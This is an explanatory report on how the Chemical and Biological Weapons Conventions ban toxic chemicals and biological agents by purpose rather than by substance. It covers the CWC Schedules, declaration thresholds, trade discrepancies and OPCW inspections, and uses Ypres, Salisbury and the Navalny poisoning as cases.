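# Purpose-based prohibitions in the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions

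## What it means to ban a purpose rather than a substance

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) outlaw poison and disease as weapons. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, and the CWC followed in 1993 and 1997. Nearly every state belongs to both. The treaties define their bans by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden substances. A toxic chemical, a germ or a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces) is banned unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty allows, and in a type and amount that fit that purpose. Diplomats and lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, though the phrase appears in neither text.

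### Chlorine, and three ways to write a rule

On 22 April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near the Belgian town of Ypres. Other armies then used gas too, and by the end of the First World War it had caused 1.3 million casualties, including more than 90,000 deaths, according to *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, an article from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). Chlorine also purifies drinking water and is a raw material for much of the chemical industry. World production passed 59 million tonnes in 2012, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). At that rate, the world produces the amount released at Ypres in about a minute and a half.

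No government would give up chlorine to prevent another gas attack like the one at Ypres. A cap on national stocks would not help much either, because a country's waterworks and paper mills need enough chlorine for a great many attacks. Attackers have taken chlorine straight from civilian supplies instead of making it themselves. EUISS recounts that in 1990 the Tamil Tigers ran low on conventional munitions while besieging a Sri Lankan army fort and used chlorine containers from a nearby paper mill. Between October 2006 and July 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq intercepted lorries carrying liquid chlorine to Baghdad for water purification and blew them up. The attacks stopped when the Iraqi government halted the shipments.

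A rule about a dangerous material can ban the material itself, cap its quantity or ban a purpose. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles banned the material itself, by forbidding Germany to manufacture or import poison gas. The CWC caps the quantity of chemicals that have almost no use outside weapons, such as sarin and sulphur mustard. Each member may hold at most one tonne of them in total, even for permitted purposes. For chlorine, the CWC bans only a purpose. A member may make and keep as much as its industry can use, but none for weapons.

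Governments that want to limit advanced AI have a similar choice, because the same chips can train a powerful new model or run ordinary commercial software. A stock limit would cap how many AI chips a country may own. A use limit would instead restrict what the owner does with them, for instance by capping the compute (the total number of calculations) used in a single training run.

### The two definitions

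Article II of the CWC, which NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces, defines chemical weapons as chemicals, munitions and equipment, "together or separately". The chemicals include any that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through their action on life processes, whatever their origin and wherever they are made. They also include precursors, meaning any reactant used at any stage in producing such a chemical. On that wording alone, chlorine is a chemical weapon, and so is much of what a pharmaceutical plant stores.

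The exception narrows the definition again, because toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that this wording makes prohibition the default, and the holder's peaceful purpose is what takes a chemical out of the definition. Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore not a chemical weapon in law, but chlorine from the same plant becomes one when somebody sets it aside to fill a bomb.

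Even a lawful purpose exempts a chemical only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, calls this the principle of consistency in its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. A state may, for example, synthesise a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks. If it made fifty tonnes, the stock would be illegal even if the defence ministry sincerely meant to use it for testing masks. Inspectors can identify and weigh a chemical more easily than they can establish what a state intends to do with it.

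The CWC classifies chemicals by their intended purpose, but munitions and equipment by their design. It covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. An empty shell built to carry sarin is a chemical weapon even if there is no sarin in the country. The lorries that al-Qaeda in Iraq blew up were ordinary lorries and would not have met the design test, but the chlorine inside was a chemical weapon because of what the group meant to do with it. Each component counts as a chemical weapon by itself, so a state cannot avoid the ban by keeping the parts separate.

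The BWC is older and much terser than the CWC. Its Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain two categories of items. The first is germs, other biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, "of types and in quantities that have ..." for peaceful purposes. The second is weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in armed conflict or for other hostile purposes. The treaty doesn't define a biological agent as the CWC defines a toxic chemical. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a 2021 note for the United Nations, the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov describes a "type/quantity/purpose" test that takes the place of a definition.

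The CWC requires a holder of toxic chemicals to intend them for permitted purposes and to hold only types and quantities consistent with those purposes. The BWC's clause on agents contains no word for intention. It combines purpose, type and amount in the single word "justification", which suggests a test of what a stock could reasonably be for rather than what its owner privately had in mind. Both treaties cover toxins, so ricin, the poison in castor beans, is a toxic chemical under the CWC and a toxin under the BWC.

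### What each treaty permits

Article II(9) of the CWC contains a closed list of four permitted purposes, which the treaty calls "purposes not prohibited":

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes, which is where chlorine for waterworks belongs;
- protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as the testing of gas masks;
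- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, which lets armies use white phosphorus for smoke although it is poisonous;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists legitimate purposes but, as the OPCW notes, does not define "chemical weapons purposes". Its negotiators therefore had to agree on the legitimate uses of poisons and did not have to foresee every hostile one.

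Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether tear gas is lawful depends on the purpose it is used for. Police may fire it at rioters, but Article I forbids the same state to use it as a method of warfare. Members must tell the OPCW the name, structure and registry number of each chemical they keep for riot control. However, Article II does not define law enforcement, which leaves room for argument about which uses count.

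The BWC's shorter list allows only "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no category for law enforcement or for military uses that do not rely on disease. Tuzmukhamedov reads "prophylactic" and "protective" as covering such things as vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and filtration systems. Article X gives the prevention of disease as an example of a peaceful purpose, but no article defines "peaceful". On Tuzmukhamedov's reading, research on defence against biological weapons is lawful but awkward, because a laboratory testing a vaccine against a dangerous germ generally has to keep the germ.

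### From banning use to banning possession

The older, simpler rule in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade, where the first proposal covered only poison gas and Poland suggested adding bacteriological warfare. It did not ban development, manufacture or storage, and states went on making the weapons in quantity. According to EUISS, the combined American and Soviet chemical stockpiles may have exceeded 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes in the last decade of the Cold War.

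A treaty that bans only the use of toxic chemicals or pathogens in war needs no exception for the chemicals used to treat drinking water, because that use is already outside the ban. If the treaty also bans production and possession, its drafters must either name the forbidden substances or find some other way to distinguish a weapon from an industrial chemical or a vaccine laboratory's cultures.

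By the 1960s it was already plain that a ban listing substances by name would miss any discovered later. Chemists looking for insecticides had discovered the nerve agents in the late 1930s, so a list of war gases drawn up at Geneva in 1925 would have left out the deadliest ones. A commission of the United Nations Security Council had faced the same problem in 1948 when it defined weapons of mass destruction, and its definition included "any weapons developed in the future" with effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb and the other weapons it named.

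Negotiations on the biological treaty grew out of proposals to the UN General Assembly in 1966. They stalled for several years over whether to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. In 1971 the disarmament committee in Geneva agreed to deal with biological weapons first. On 5 August that year the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six allied states submitted an identical one. The General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

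Because the 1971 text covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", a germ engineered decades later falls under Article I without any amendment. Article XII also provides for a review conference to take account of new scientific and technological developments. In both treaties, states promise "never" to do the forbidden things in any circumstances. Tuzmukhamedov reads this as giving up reciprocity, so that a state may not keep these weapons to answer in kind. The BWC does not expressly ban use, but its members have closed that gap by declaring at successive review conferences that use would violate the treaty. *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons*, a legal factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that use would be a violation because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

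Article IX of the BWC committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. Those negotiations took two more decades, and the CWC's negotiators kept the purpose test. EUISS reads the CWC's definition as covering all toxic chemicals, "past, present, and yet to be discovered".

### What possession no longer proves

This breadth makes violations harder to prove. If a treaty bans an object, an inspector only has to find it, and if it caps a quantity, the inspector has to count or weigh. Under a ban on purpose, possession alone does not prove a violation, because a tank of chlorine or a flask of anthrax bacteria may be held for a permitted or a prohibited purpose. The inspector has to find out what the material is for. That purpose can also change while the material stays where it is, so a finding that was correct in March may be wrong by June.

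The definitions partly offset this difficulty. A shell designed to scatter nerve agent has no civilian use, and holding a chemical with hardly any peaceful use is almost proof of a weapons purpose. For everything else, outsiders rely mainly on the types and quantities clause, which lets them compare what a state holds with what its stated purpose would need. The comparison depends on how much they know about that purpose, and the needs of a waterworks are much easier to estimate than those of a secret defence laboratory.

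The CWC has three lists of chemicals, the Schedules, which determine what members must declare and open to inspection. Their annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". But purpose is hard to judge, which makes a list tempting. Many commentators read the ban as if it covered only the scheduled chemicals, EUISS observes, and Russia now leans toward that reading, although it did not during the negotiations. Chlorine is not on any of the Schedules. The Trench gives two reasons: no negotiator in the late 1980s or early 1990s expected anyone to use it as a weapon again, and the volumes in trade would have overwhelmed any system of inspection. The CWC's ban therefore covers weapons that its routine checks do not, including chlorine, the first major gas weapon of the last century.

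### Members and institutions

The CWC has 193 parties, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties to the BWC. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed that treaty but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed it. Egypt and Israel are therefore parties to neither treaty, while Syria is a party only to the CWC, which it joined in 2013.

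The larger difference between the treaties is institutional. The CWC created the OPCW, which has a permanent staff of inspectors, an executive council and an annual conference of all the members. In July 2023 its inspectors finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The BWC has no such organisation and no verification procedure. Its members set up a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva in 2006 to help with administration and the voluntary exchange of information, and they normally hold a review conference every five years. A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

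## Declaring the chemical industry: lists, thresholds and reports

Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the CWC requires its members to report facts that can indicate them: which chemicals a factory made or used, how much, and where they went. Article VI gives every member the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, the member must ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else, and must send the OPCW yearly reports, called declarations, on the relevant factories. The OPCW compares these declarations with each other and sends inspectors to some of the sites.

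### Four groups of chemicals

The CWC's reporting rules sort chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much of them industry needs, because no organisation could process reports on every toxic chemical in industrial use. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty text with its later amendments, gives the criteria for placing a chemical on each of the three Schedules and the thresholds for a fourth group of unlisted chemicals.

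Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed as weapons, or that closely resemble such weapons, and that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. For example, thiodiglycol is a solvent used by ink makers and a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas weapon of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

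The fourth group covers almost any other carbon compound, if a site makes enough of it. These "discrete organic chemicals" are included even if they are not dangerous, because equipment that makes a pesticide or a drug may also be able to make a weapon. A lower threshold applies to compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

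| Group | Main test for listing | Example | Declaration threshold (per year) | Routine inspection threshold (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past weapon or high risk; little or no permitted use | Sarin | Any production at a state's main facility or for protective purposes; more than 100 g at other research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | None: every declared facility is open to inspection |
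| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | Significant risk; no large commercial production | BZ, an incapacitating agent | More than 1 kg | More than 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | As above | PFIB, a by-product of making fluorine-based plastics | More than 100 kg | More than 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Important for making a Schedule 1 or toxic Schedule 2 chemical; no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
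| Schedule 3 | Past weapon, precursor or other risk; possible large commercial production | Phosgene | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | None | Acetic acid | More than 200 tonnes in total at a site, or 30 tonnes of one compound with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine at a plant | More than 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one such compound |

A site is declarable under Schedule 2 if it produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount of a chemical in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals, only production counts. A factory that buys 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and turns all of it into something else has nothing to declare as a site.

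The national totals have the same gap. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a member reports how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. The OPCW can use those figures to draw up a rough material balance, which compares what came in with what went out. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the totals cover production, imports and exports but not consumption, so the OPCW cannot complete the balance.

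### A quantity cap for the most dangerous chemicals

Schedule 1 has much tighter rules. A member may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which excludes ordinary industry, farming and law enforcement. The types and quantities must be "strictly limited" to what those purposes can justify. The one-tonne cap applies both to a country's total and to the amount it acquires in any one year.

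The treaty also limits the equipment used to make Schedule 1 chemicals. A state must normally make them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the production line may not run continuously. The state may approve a second site to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and further sites to make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from declarations and inspections.

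The purpose test still applies below the ceiling, so a state that kept 900 kg of sarin for an attack would break the treaty. If inspectors found 1.1 tonnes, they would not need to consider its purpose. The negotiators could set the ceiling this low because the permitted uses of sarin require very little of it, whereas a one-tonne limit on phosgene would close a large part of the plastics industry.

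Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals is almost as restricted. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. In 1999, members relaxed the notice period for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty. Before selling a Schedule 3 chemical to one of those states, a member must obtain a certificate from the recipient government that names the end user and end use and promises that the use is permitted.

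### From a British plant to The Hague

The CWC binds states, so each member needs domestic law to obtain information from companies. Article VII requires each member to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law and to designate a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Britain's National Authority is a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The Act, passed in 1996, obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to answer the authority's questions and admit OPCW inspectors.

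Suppose a British ink maker mixed four tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 precursor, into its products in 2024. That is above the one-tonne threshold for declaration but below the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the UK government's guidance for such sites, explains that each Schedule 2 declaration threshold is a tenth of the corresponding inspection threshold. Early in 2025 the firm would have entered its return in the authority's online database, giving the site's address, the plant's main activities and capacity, and the tonnage.

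The firm would also have stated a purpose, which the treaty requires in specific terms. The firm reports whether it processed or consumed the chemical on site, sold it within the country, exported it or did something else with it. It specifies the type of product for on-site use and the destination countries for exports. An inspector can compare those answers with invoices, stock records and the equipment in the building.

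The National Authority then assembles the country's declaration. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 to the OPCW on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before the deadline, through an electronic system for classified documents. Any other member may ask the OPCW for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, which includes the names of their chemicals but not the tonnages.

Members also declare their plans. Forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities are due 90 days before the year begins, and those for Schedule 2 and 3 sites 60 days before. Britain sent its forecasts for 2026 in August and September 2025. If a Schedule 2 or 3 site later plans more activity than was forecast, the member must declare the extra activity at least five days before it starts. An inspector who finds an undeclared production run can therefore cite a breach of the reporting rules, whatever the run was for.

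In 2025, one British organisation declared Schedule 1 chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 chemicals, none declared Schedule 3 chemicals and 66 declared unlisted organic chemicals. A further category, with 253 organisations, covers smaller amounts that go only into the national totals. That number is high because Britain sets no minimum amount for reporting. In its guidance, the UK government asks for a return from anyone who produced, imported or exported a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, and from anyone who processed or consumed a Schedule 2 chemical. The authority also licensed 11 organisations to hold Schedule 1 chemicals, two of which may make them. The licences help it keep the national total of Schedule 1 chemicals under a tonne.

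The fourth group is also the largest in India. According to the country's National Authority, NACWC, 602 of India's 680 declared sites in 2023 made unlisted organic chemicals. Declarations for these sites contain the least detail. They give the owner, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a production range such as "above 10,000 tonnes", but need not include the names or purposes of the chemicals.

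### How many members declare, and how promptly

Declarations on the past year are due 90 days after it ends. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 members with something to declare for 2025 met the deadline of 31 March 2026, as did six that reported having nothing to declare. For 2024, the figures were 69 and seven.

Many members that miss the deadline declare later. Belgium missed the 2025 deadline by one day, and Kuwait by almost a year. By the end of March 2026, 90 of the 193 members had declared activities for 2024, another 11 had reported having none, and the remaining 92 had sent nothing. Many of those 92 probably have little chemical industry, but the OPCW cannot tell from a missing declaration whether a country had no activity or its government failed to collect the data.

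Some governments lack the legal power to collect the information needed for declarations. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, reports that 14 of the conference's 24 countries had comprehensive legislation to carry out the CWC, five had partial legislation and five had none. Two of the countries with no legislation are outside the treaty.

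States are more punctual when declaring the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities sent their plans for 2026 by the 2 October 2025 deadline. Belgium, Finland and Serbia sent theirs within the next five weeks.

### Why exporters' and importers' figures disagree

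Members report how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they traded with every other country, so the OPCW receives figures from both the importer and the exporter. Comparing them is its best way to check a declaration without an inspection. A government that wanted to divert an imported precursor could leave the import out of its own declaration, but the exporter's declaration would still include it.

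In practice the two figures usually differ. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reports that members declared 1,603 transfers in 2019, of which 817 were above the declaration thresholds. Of those 817, 581 (71 per cent) showed discrepancies, involving 92 states. Rates in earlier years were similar.

States mostly give mundane explanations for discrepancies. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), drafting errors are among the most common. Officials report litres as kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a comma as the decimal mark. A cargo that leaves port in December and arrives in January appears in different years' declarations and produces a discrepancy in each. An exporter may name a country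 the shipment passed through instead of its destination, and a government may not know what goes through its free ports.

Other discrepancies arise even when both governments follow their own rules. The OPCW requires no declaration of a mixture with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor but lets members set a stricter limit, so a country may count mixtures that its trading partner leaves out. In one of the OPCW's worked examples, the exporter uses a 10 per cent limit and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importer uses 30 per cent and declares 21 tonnes. In another, both countries ask only companies that trade a tonne or more to report, although the treaty's threshold applies to the national total. The exporter declares 1.2 tonnes and the importer 2.6 tonnes for the same trade, because different companies fall below the cut-off in each country.

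The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reviewed the explanations for the 2015 discrepancies and concluded that differences in national rules and data collection were the most common causes. Members had already agreed in 2008 to define imports and exports by the physical movement of the chemical. Customs codes were another obstacle. Until 2017, phosgene shared a six-digit code with phosphorus trichloride and several other chemicals, so customs offices could not separate them in their statistics. The World Customs Organization then gave individual codes to most of the 33 most traded Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

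When two states' figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, the OPCW writes to both states, which look for the cause and reply on a standard form. They may answer "not identified", meaning that the government has checked its data and found no error. If both governments give that answer, the discrepancy remains unresolved.

Declarations do not match for seven in ten large transfers, so a discrepancy by itself is weak evidence of diversion, and a real diversion could pass for a clerical error. The OPCW also allows a generous tolerance for bulk chemicals. It does not pursue a gap of up to 30 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical, which is almost a fifth of the weight of chlorine that German forces released at Ypres. Comparing declarations is more useful for detecting a large and repeated diversion, which would leave the same gap in the same direction every year.

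### Weapons that are on no list

Chlorine is not in the Schedules, and it falls outside the fourth group because it contains no carbon, so a plant can make a million tonnes of it without declaring anything. The lists also omit almost all natural poisons. Schedule 1 includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

A newly invented weapon is also missing from the lists until members add it. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. Both survived, but a woman who later came into contact with the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

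The agent used in Salisbury was not on any Schedule at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon because somebody intended it for murder. If the Schedules had defined the ban, Russia could have answered that the substance was lawful. Instead, the British and Russian governments argued about who had used it.

The omission did affect declarations. A state that made the agent for defence research did not have to count it towards the one-tonne ceiling or make it in the small facility. Because the compound contains phosphorus and fluorine, a plant making more than 30 tonnes of it a year would have come under the rules for unlisted organic chemicals, but the declaration would not have had to name it. The CWC separately requires states to declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories, whether or not the chemicals are listed, but this relies on governments that are violating the treaty to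 report themselves.

In 2019 members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the lists since the treaty entered into force in 1997. Two of the families and the individual chemical are Novichoks, and the third family consists of unrelated nerve agents called carbamates. The family entries describe general structures with interchangeable parts, so each one covers a great many compounds. OPCW (2020) explained to members that the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules apply to the new entries.

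Changing a Schedule is easier than amending the treaty itself. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no member state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If one objects, the full conference can decide by a two-thirds majority, and no parliament has to ratify the result. Even so, the additions took effect only on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack in Salisbury.

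### The poison that killed Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and died in a Siberian prison camp in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that laboratory tests on samples from Navalny had detected epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison frogs. Russia rejects the accusation. In July 2026, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two research laboratories over the development of the poisons used in Salisbury and against Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026).

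Epibatidine is not on any of the Schedules, but like ricin it is a toxin, so both treaties cover it. Neither treaty permits its use to kill a prisoner, whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory.

Declarations could hardly have given a warning, because a fatal dose of epibatidine is far too small to reach any reporting threshold. The types and quantities clause does not help much either. Pharmacologists use epibatidine to study how nerve cells respond to nicotine, so an amount that could kill one person would look normal in a research laboratory. The case against Russia therefore rests on the samples and on who had control of the prisoner.

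## Inspecting the chemical industry

The OPCW sends inspectors to check some of its members' declarations. It reports that they had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025. These routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. The CWC covers all other sites through a separate procedure, the challenge inspection, which one member can demand on the territory of another.

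### A routine inspection, step by step

If the British ink maker that used four tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024 uses 12 tonnes the next year, it passes the ten-tonne threshold and the OPCW may inspect the plant. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains to firms in this position what happens next.

The OPCW must give a Schedule 2 site at least 48 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive. Sites that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals get 120 hours. For a Schedule 1 facility, the OPCW must give at least 24 hours' notice before the team enters the country. A firm could move drums or tidy its records in that time, but it would find it harder to strip out pipework or remove every trace of a chemical from a reactor.

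Two to four inspectors land at a designated airport and hand over their mandate, a document that names the site and the aims of the visit. They are to verify that activity at the site matches its declaration, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes. British officials check the inspectors' equipment against an approved list and must get the team to the plant within 12 hours. Two of these officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with the inspectors throughout.

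At the plant, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours on the site's layout, its products and the basis of its declaration. Declarations do not describe manufacturing processes, so without the briefing the inspectors would know little about how the plant works. They may then tour the site before agreeing a plan for the detailed inspection.

A physical inspection can show whether the equipment suits the declared product. An inspector would question heavy ventilation and gas-tight enclosures around a vessel that supposedly mixes ink. However, many ordinary plants could make a weapons chemical with the equipment they already have, and an inspector cannot tell from that capability what the owner plans to do with it.

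The company's records are more likely to reveal a diversion. Suppose the ink maker began the year with one tonne of thiodiglycol, bought 12 tonnes and finished with 1.5 tonnes. It must have used 11.5 tonnes. If each tonne of ink takes 50 kg, the production logs and sales invoices should show about 230 tonnes of ink. If they show only 170 tonnes, three tonnes of thiodiglycol are missing. To hide the gap, the firm would have to forge purchase, production and sales records that agree with each other. If the records balance, inspectors have good evidence that the firm didn't divert thiodiglycol last year, but no evidence about what it will do next year.

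Inspectors can also take samples, and the team may then grow to six. They compare the results with a database of chemical signatures whose entries the Executive Council approves. A residue in a reactor or waste pipe could reveal a Schedule 1 chemical missing from the firm's records. Sampling is less useful for checking a declared chemical, since an ink maker that declared thiodiglycol, for example, will have traces of it. Inspectors also rarely take samples. They did so on 11 industry inspections in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and six in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

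Inspections may last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or unlisted-chemical site. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit. After an inspection, the team has up to 24 hours to write its preliminary findings. According to India's National Authority, the team leader and an official of the host country sign these findings, and the OPCW sends its final report within ten days for comment. Governments treat both documents as confidential, so outsiders see only yearly totals.

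Inspectors seem mostly to correct paperwork. The OPCW reports that they recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industry inspections in 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues that required further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Three teams sent to sites making unlisted chemicals found that the sites had been listed for inspection only because of declaration errors. Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, including one at a store of old chemical weapons, and none left unresolved issues, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

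### What the host may cover up

Inspections of chemical plants could expose trade secrets and military secrets, so the CWC allows managed access, under which the host limits what inspectors see. The treaty sets out the methods in its rules for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random. It may also limit sample analysis to testing whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. A host that uses these powers must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way.

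The British guide provides for managed access at routine inspections too, and the escort team advises the company on how to apply it. A firm might hide the temperature settings on a reactor and show the inspectors purchase records instead. The ink maker's recipe is commercially sensitive, but the inspectors need to know only how much thiodiglycol goes into each tonne of ink.

Limiting sample analysis to scheduled chemicals protects a company's unpatented products, but the analysis would miss a new weapon that is not yet on any Schedule. Before members added the Novichoks to the Schedules in 2019, a laboratory that made one could have passed such a test.

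### Which sites the inspectors visit

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection largely by risk. For sites making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, a computer draws at random from the declared sites, weighted so that some are more likely to be chosen. The treaty requires the weights to reflect a fair geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site. For sites making unlisted chemicals, it also allows proposals from members, on a basis they must agree among themselves. According to the British guide, the selection also takes account of whether inspectors have visited a site before and, if so, when they last did.

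The weighting is least informative for the largest group of sites, those that make unlisted chemicals. Their declarations need not name the chemicals, so the computer has little information to distinguish a maker of acetic acid from a plant that could switch to making nerve agents. An inspection supplies the missing detail, but only for the site visited.

The treaty also caps inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites. Each year, a member may receive no more than three inspections across both kinds of site, plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. In 2024, one British organisation declared Schedule 3 chemicals and 69 declared unlisted ones. If each had a single site, Britain's ceiling was six. It received six such inspections that year, all at unlisted-chemical sites.

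Any country with more than 340 such sites is at the maximum of 20 inspections a year. Even if every permitted inspection in India went to its 602 makers of unlisted chemicals, a full round would take 30 years. A country with ten sites could receive three inspections a year, enough to visit them all in less than four years. The cap spreads the burden among governments, but it also lowers the chance of a visit for a plant in one of the largest chemical industries. China, which has the largest, received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That total covers all types of site since 1997.

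No national cap applies to Schedule 2 inspections, although no single site may receive more than two a year.

### How often an average site is visited

The table shows the number of sites open to routine inspection at the end of 2024 divided by the number of inspections that year, using figures from the OPCW's annual report. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average interval between visits | Inspector-days per visit |
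|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years | 11 |

The intervals are averages, and individual sites vary a good deal. In Britain's experience, inspectors visit Schedule 2 sites every three or four years. The 37-year average for Schedule 3 somewhat overstates how long sites go without inspection, because many large sites make chemicals from several groups. When inspectors visit such a site for one group, the OPCW treats it as already inspected in the random draw for the others.

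The OPCW carried out 241 inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. From 2020 to 2024, the OPCW carried out 487 fewer inspections than it would have at the earlier rate, or about two years' worth.

Members have not agreed to make up the loss. In a November 2025 budget decision, they approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India objected to the lower figure, arguing in *Agenda 10(e): Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections in 2026 without nominal growth in the budget. India (2025) later told the full conference that 241 would restore the old level and should not count as an increase. Britain also supports a return to 241, according to the UK government's *Statement to the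 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

The 2027 budget was preliminary, and members agreed to reassess the organisation's finances during 2026. The Executive Council made a decision on the draft on 7 October, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents*.

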